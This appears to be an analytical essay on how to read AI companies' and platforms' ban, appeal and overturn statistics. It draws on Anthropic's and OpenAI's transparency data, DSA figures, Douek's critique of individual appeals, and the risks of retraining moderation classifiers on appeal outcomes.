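The appeal rate is the number of appeals divided by the number of decisions that users could have appealed. The overturn rate is the number of overturned decisions divided by the number of appeals. The true error rate is the share of all decisions that were wrong, whether or not anyone appealed them. For bans, it is the share of closed accounts that should have stayed open, so it doesn't cover people who broke the rules and kept their accounts.

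A company can count appeals and overturns from its own files. It can't count wrong decisions the same way, because it doesn't know about the ones that nobody contested or that its reviewers upheld by mistake. Let *e* be the true error rate, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. If reviewers never lift a correct ban, then

overturned bans ÷ all bans = *e* × *a* × *r*.

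A transparency report gives the left side, which was 0.37% for Anthropic in early 2026. Finding *e* also requires *a* and *r*, which companies don't normally publish.

The overturn rate also depends on how many rightly banned people appeal. If 100 wrongly banned users win their appeals and 900 spammers lose theirs, the overturn rate is 10%. If another 1,000 spammers appeal and lose, the rate falls to 5%, even though the company has made the same number of mistakes.

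### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes its figures every six months on its Transparency Hub page. The table combines the latest edition with those of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. The three columns on the right are calculated from the rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Overturns per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
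| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. Several things could have raised the overturn rate from about 3% to about 11%:

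- **More of the bans were wrong.** A system that suddenly closes eight times as many accounts may be catching more innocent people.
- **The reasons for bans changed.** The first two editions mention only violations of the usage policy. Later ones add the terms of service and the rules on supported countries. A user can disprove a mistake about her location more easily than a mistake about what a conversation meant. However, Anthropic added these grounds in the edition for late 2025, when the overturn rate was still about 3%, so the new wording can't explain the rise unless the mix of bans also changed later.
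- **One fault affected many people.** At the earlier overturn rate, 398,000 appeals would have produced about 13,000 overturns. A single faulty batch that led to 29,000 successful appeals would account for the rest.
- **Reviewers changed.** They may have become more accurate or more lenient, or received better information from users.
- **Different people appealed.** More of the wrongly banned users may have found the form, or fewer of the others may have tried.
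- **The counting changed.** For example, the company might have begun to count accounts it restored in bulk as successful appeals.

The appeal rate is weak evidence about who was banned. If most of the extra bans had hit throwaway accounts whose owners didn't care about losing them, the rate should have fallen, but it hardly changed. However, people who run such accounts can also automate appeals. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing the reasons for its bans and reversals.

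### Two companies with identical figures

Suppose two companies each ban 1,000,000 accounts, receive 35,400 appeals and overturn 4,347 bans. Both have an appeal rate of 3.5% and an overturn rate of 12.3%.

At company A, 2% of the bans are wrong. Of the wrongly banned users, 30% appeal, and reviewers miss 30% of the errors that reach them. Of the rightly banned users, 3% appeal, and 0.5% of those appeals succeed. At company B, 0.7% of the bans are wrong, about 62% of the wrongly banned users appeal, and reviewers restore all of those who appeal and no one else.

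| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Appeals by wrongly banned users | 6,000 | 4,347 |
| Wrongful bans overturned | 4,200 | 4,347 |
| Appeals by rightly banned users | 29,400 | 31,053 |
| Correct bans overturned | 147 | 0 |
| **Total appeals** | **35,400** | **35,400** |
| **Total overturns** | **4,347** | **4,347** |
| Wrongful bans left in place | 15,800 | 2,653 |

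Company A makes almost three times as many mistakes as company B and leaves six times as many uncorrected. Readers cannot work this out from the totals for bans, appeals and overturns.

The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic. If all 42,000 of its overturns corrected real mistakes, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. The total would be about 200,000 with company A's values for *a* and *r*, and about 68,000 with company B's. Both sets of values are invented, so neither total is an estimate of what happened, but they show how much the total depends on *a* and *r*, which Anthropic hasn't published.

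#### What a random audit adds

Auditors could tell the two companies apart by examining a random sample of all bans at each, including those that nobody appealed and those since reversed. In a sample of 2,000 from each company, they should find about 40 wrongful bans at company A and 14 at company B. Sampling variation would usually keep company A's count between 28 and 52 and company B's between 7 and 22, so auditors would rarely confuse the two. A sample of 200 would be too small, because they would expect only about four wrongful bans at company A and one at company B.

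The auditors need to be very accurate because wrongful bans are rare. If they mistakenly judged 0.5% of company B's correct bans to be wrong, they would add about ten false errors to the 14 real ones and overstate the error rate by 70%. A second auditor should therefore check every ban that the first judged wrong, and some of those that the first approved.

A separate sample of rejected appeals would show how often reviewers wrongly reject them. At company A, 1,800 of the 31,053 rejected appeals came from wrongly banned users, so a sample of 300 should include about 17 of them. A sample at company B would include none. This test takes less work than the main audit, but it doesn't cover the 14,000 people at company A who were wrongly banned and didn't appeal.

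### The European figures

The EU has far more data on appeals than any AI company publishes. According to the European Commission, users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own procedures since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The platforms mostly judged these cases by their own rules. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's terms rather than removing content reported as illegal.

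The largest platforms now use a common template for their transparency reports. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an independent tally of the reports for the second half of 2025, found that platforms wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million (39.1%) of the 45.3 million decisions that users had complained about.

That total leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints without their outcomes. The combined rate would be 28% if Google had rejected all of them and 56% if it had granted them all. The missing outcomes therefore leave a 28-point range, which is wider than the 9-point gap between the Commission's 30% and the tally's 39%.

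| Service | Complaints | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

The tally describes the reversal rate as the nearest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate, but it is at best a very rough one. Google Shopping's reversal rate is nine times YouTube's, yet Google owns both, and it seems unlikely to make mistakes nine times as often about products as about videos.

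#### Why the rates can't be compared

A reversal can mean different things on different services. A shop might lose a listing because a safety certificate is missing, send the certificate and get the listing back. The platform would then report a reversal even though its original decision was correct. Such cases could partly explain why marketplaces have such high reversal rates, since a creator whose video broke a rule usually has no such document to send.

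Companies also choose which appeals to count as valid. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, which covers appeals about past reports, lists 161 appeals. The company classed 159 as "invalid", rejected two and approved none. The choice hardly matters with so few appeals, but it can matter for a larger service. If a service receives 1,000 appeals, classes 600 as invalid and grants 100, its overturn rate is 10% of all appeals or 25% of valid ones.

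The difficulty of appealing also affects the share of appeals that succeed. In the AppealMod experiment on Reddit, moderators granted 11% of ordinary appeals, but 32% of the appeals they saw when users had to complete a form first. The experiment assigned users to the two processes at random, so the original bans were comparable.

Platforms can also limit who complains. YouTube suspended users about 1.5 million times in half a year for filing manifestly unfounded complaints, more than 90% of all such suspensions in the tally. YouTube may receive very many unfounded complaints, which would help explain its low reversal rate. But if it also suspends people with reasonable cases, some of its mistakes will never appear in the figures.

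Results from outside bodies are also hard to compare. According to the Commission, which counted disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. In the second half, 6,641 of the 7,770 decisions counted, or 85.5%, went against the platform. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the platforms got worse, because a body can rule against a platform by default when the platform sends no evidence. Appeals Centre Europe did so in most of its cases.

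A company's own rate over time is a better guide if its rules, appeal form and counting method stay the same. Even then, a change in the rate is a reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause.

#### OpenAI's complaint data

OpenAI's main transparency page has less information about bans than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives totals there for government requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans, appeals or overturned decisions. It publishes its complaint data separately, in the EU's standard spreadsheets, which for 2025 cover only users in the EU.

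Readers need the accompanying letter to interpret the spreadsheets. OpenAI explains that a blank field means the category doesn't apply, while a zero means nothing happened. If OpenAI takes several actions over one item, such as hiding it and closing the account, it counts each action. Counting warnings as suspensions, as OpenAI does, also distorts the rates. Suppose the company sends 1,000 warnings and imposes 200 bans, and 20 of the banned users appeal. The appeal rate for bans is 10%, but dividing the appeals by the 1,200 reported "suspensions" gives 1.7%.

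Reporting times in hours can also hide hasty decisions. OpenAI reports its median times to act this way, and "0 hours" means between one and 30 minutes. If it reports complaint times the same way, a reader couldn't tell a careful half-hour review from a rejection within a minute.

An appeal rate or overturn rate calculated from these spreadsheets therefore shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI could make comparison easier by reporting appeals against bans separately, with the number granted, rejected and still undecided.

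### Douek's objection

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks individual appeals are a poor way to hold a moderation system to account, even with better statistics. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that lawmakers have wrongly imagined platforms as courts that decide one case after another. She says that giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre" at the scale of social media.

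She gave several reasons in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*. The first is that the people who appeal are an "arbitrary pool". In one quarter, the Oversight Board received 20 times as many appeals from people who had lost their own content as from people who wanted someone else's removed. This is presumably because people care more about their own posts, not because Facebook was 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A company that learned only from appeals would therefore learn a lot about wrongful removals and little about the harmful posts it had missed. For example, members of a private group planning violence won't report one another.

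Douek also thinks the most important decisions happen before anyone posts, when companies decide how to spread content, which errors to prefer and who may influence enforcement. If a platform's lobbyists can get a politician's post restored, an appeal might correct the result in one case, but Douek would separate the lobbyists from the moderators to prevent such interference. She also favours published plans, audits and claims that combine many complaints.

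Finally, she doubts that more procedure makes decisions more accurate. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and each extra step costs money and slows the system down. She asks whether a Facebook post is worth revisiting six months later, when events have moved on.

The two-company example supports the first part of her argument, since a regulator who saw only appeal figures would treat A and B alike. Her point about old posts is much weaker for accounts, because someone who lost ten years of email, or a tool they use for work, may still need it back after six months.

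#### What clusters can show

Douek accepts that individual errors can be the "canary in the coal mine" for a failure of the whole system. A cluster of similar appeals can expose such a failure, so her concession allows a reply to her objection.

Suppose a new version of a classifier wrongly bans 3,000 people who work on computer security, and 600 of them appeal within two days. If each appeal record names the rule and the classifier version, the company can see that the 600 cases share both and trace them to the kind of upstream mistake that concerns Douek. It can then find the other 2,400 people and restore their accounts without waiting for them to appeal.

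Appeal figures are less useful for detecting faults that affect small groups. If a fault affects 40 speakers of a minority language each month and 30% of them appeal, the company will receive 12 appeals among many thousands. It would notice them only if it compared the overturn rate for that language with its usual level, and 12 cases might still be too few to distinguish a fault from chance. The company also needs random samples of decisions to find errors that nobody appeals.

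Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, defends individual decisions on similar grounds. She argues that Douek misrepresents earlier research, much of which already described moderation as a complex system. Individual decisions are part of that system, so understanding it requires accurate information about them. Klonick fears that presenting the systemic and individual approaches as alternatives could undo protections for users that campaigners fought hard to win.

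In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Griffin and Stallman call for both expert oversight of the system and, in general, a way for people who lose an entire account to appeal to a human representative, perhaps with exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. Douek's argument is a persuasive case for adding audits, but it doesn't show that wrongly banned users should go without a remedy.

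### The mass suspension of June 2026

OpenAI's wrongful suspension of many accounts at once partly tests the claim that clusters of appeals reveal shared faults. The company's status updates, preserved by Pingoru, show that the suspensions happened on 5 June 2026, although an OpenAI representative later gave the date as 5 July.

At 13:26 UTC that day, OpenAI began investigating problems with logging in and with Codex, its programming tool. Less than two hours later, it announced that it had suspended some accounts by mistake. At 16:09 it said all affected services had recovered, but at 21:19 it was still finding more affected users. It closed the incident the next morning.

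The updates support part of the reply to Douek. Many wrongful suspensions had one cause, and correcting them together was far quicker than reviewing each one would have been. But OpenAI didn't say how it discovered the fault. It first described the incident as a technical problem, so its monitoring software may have detected failed logins before anyone read an appeal. OpenAI also didn't say how many accounts were affected, so we can't work out how many of those users appealed.

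In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a user on OpenAI's forum claimed that after a mass suspension, OpenAI had restored everyone who waited, while people who had appealed early and lost were stuck with a final rejection. An OpenAI representative later replied that a specialised team had reviewed the user's ban manually and that the user had been banned the day before the mass suspension, which would mean the ban was not part of it.

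The user also quoted an email in which OpenAI's support staff said they couldn't override a final decision, even when a reviewer had made it before "a broader fix was in place". If the quotation is accurate, a person affected by a real mass error could be stuck with a wrong decision because their appeal was rejected before the error was fixed.

A mass error can also distort appeal statistics. Suppose a company wrongly suspends 10,000 accounts, rejects 500 early appeals and then restores all 10,000 in bulk. If it counts only decisions made on appeal, it will report 500 extra appeals and no extra overturns, so its overturn rate will fall even though all 10,000 suspensions were wrong. If it counts every restoration as a successful appeal, the rate will jump. Companies should report bulk corrections separately.

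OpenAI had another fault three weeks later, but its *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) mentions only wrongly cancelled subscriptions, so it isn't evidence of a second mass suspension.

The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) that ChatGPT users, including some who paid $200 a month, complained in November of being banned without warning. One said OpenAI had rejected two appeals within minutes. Another suspected that the cause was a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in a different country. By 8 November, OpenAI hadn't explained the complaints or said how many people were affected. Outsiders can't tell whether the bans share a cause or whether they were mistakes. OpenAI could check by comparing the rule and software version behind each ban.

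### Using appeals to retrain a classifier

A company can use overturned decisions as training examples, so that its classifier is less likely to repeat its mistakes. Griffin and Stallman recommend relabelling the training examples that contributed to a wrongful ban. They also want reviewers to explain what the software missed. If a classifier confuses news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda, for instance, the reviewer can point out the features that distinguish them.

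The company first has to sort the overturned cases by reason, because an overturned ban doesn't always mean that the classifier was wrong about the content:

| Why the ban was overturned | What the classifier should learn |
|---|---|
| A recruiter had pasted in harmless CVs | The CVs are permitted |
| A thief had posted scams from the account | The scams are still violations |
| The company had relaxed its rule | The content is permitted from the date of the change |
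| The user proved that she was a toxicologist | Nothing from the question alone, since a poisoner could ask it too |

If the company labelled all four cases "permitted", it would teach the classifier to allow scams and dangerous questions.

Rejected appeals are risky training examples too. Company A rejected 31,053 appeals, of which 1,800 came from wrongly banned users. If it treated every rejection as a confirmed violation, almost 6% of these labels would be wrong. These errors would be in cases that both the classifier and the reviewers got wrong, so retraining would probably make the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

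#### Whose mistakes get corrected

Even accurate corrections can bias a classifier if some groups appeal more often than others. Suppose a filter wrongly bans 1,000 English speakers and 1,000 Arabic speakers. If 40% of the English speakers appeal and 80% of those win, the company gets 320 corrections from that group. If 10% of the Arabic speakers appeal and 60% of those win, perhaps because the form is in English and few reviewers read Arabic, it gets 60.

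Retraining will probably improve the filter more for English speakers, although it initially made the same number of mistakes about both groups. Total appeals may fall, and the company could take this as proof that the problem is solved.

One remedy is to weight each correction by one divided by the chance that a wrongful ban in that group leads to a correction. The weight is about 3.1 for English speakers (1 ÷ 0.32) and 16.7 for Arabic speakers (1 ÷ 0.06), so each group's corrections count as 1,000 cases. The company can estimate those chances only if it audits random bans in both languages. Weighting also can't make up for kinds of mistakes that are missing from the corrections. If all 60 Arabic corrections concern satire, the classifier will learn nothing from them about misread poetry.

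Overturned bans are all cases where the classifier was too strict, so retraining on them also pushes it toward leniency. Corrections in the other direction will probably be scarce, given Douek's 20-to-1 figure, so a company that retrains mainly on successful appeals may miss more violations. Spammers could speed this up by filing many misleading appeals, and Griffin and Stallman advise platforms to watch for coordinated misuse of the complaint system.

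Before releasing the retrained classifier, the company should test it on a random sample of recent decisions held out of the training data, including messages the old classifier allowed. It should report the results separately for each language and type of rule. The company can then see, for example, whether wrongful bans fell while missed threats doubled.
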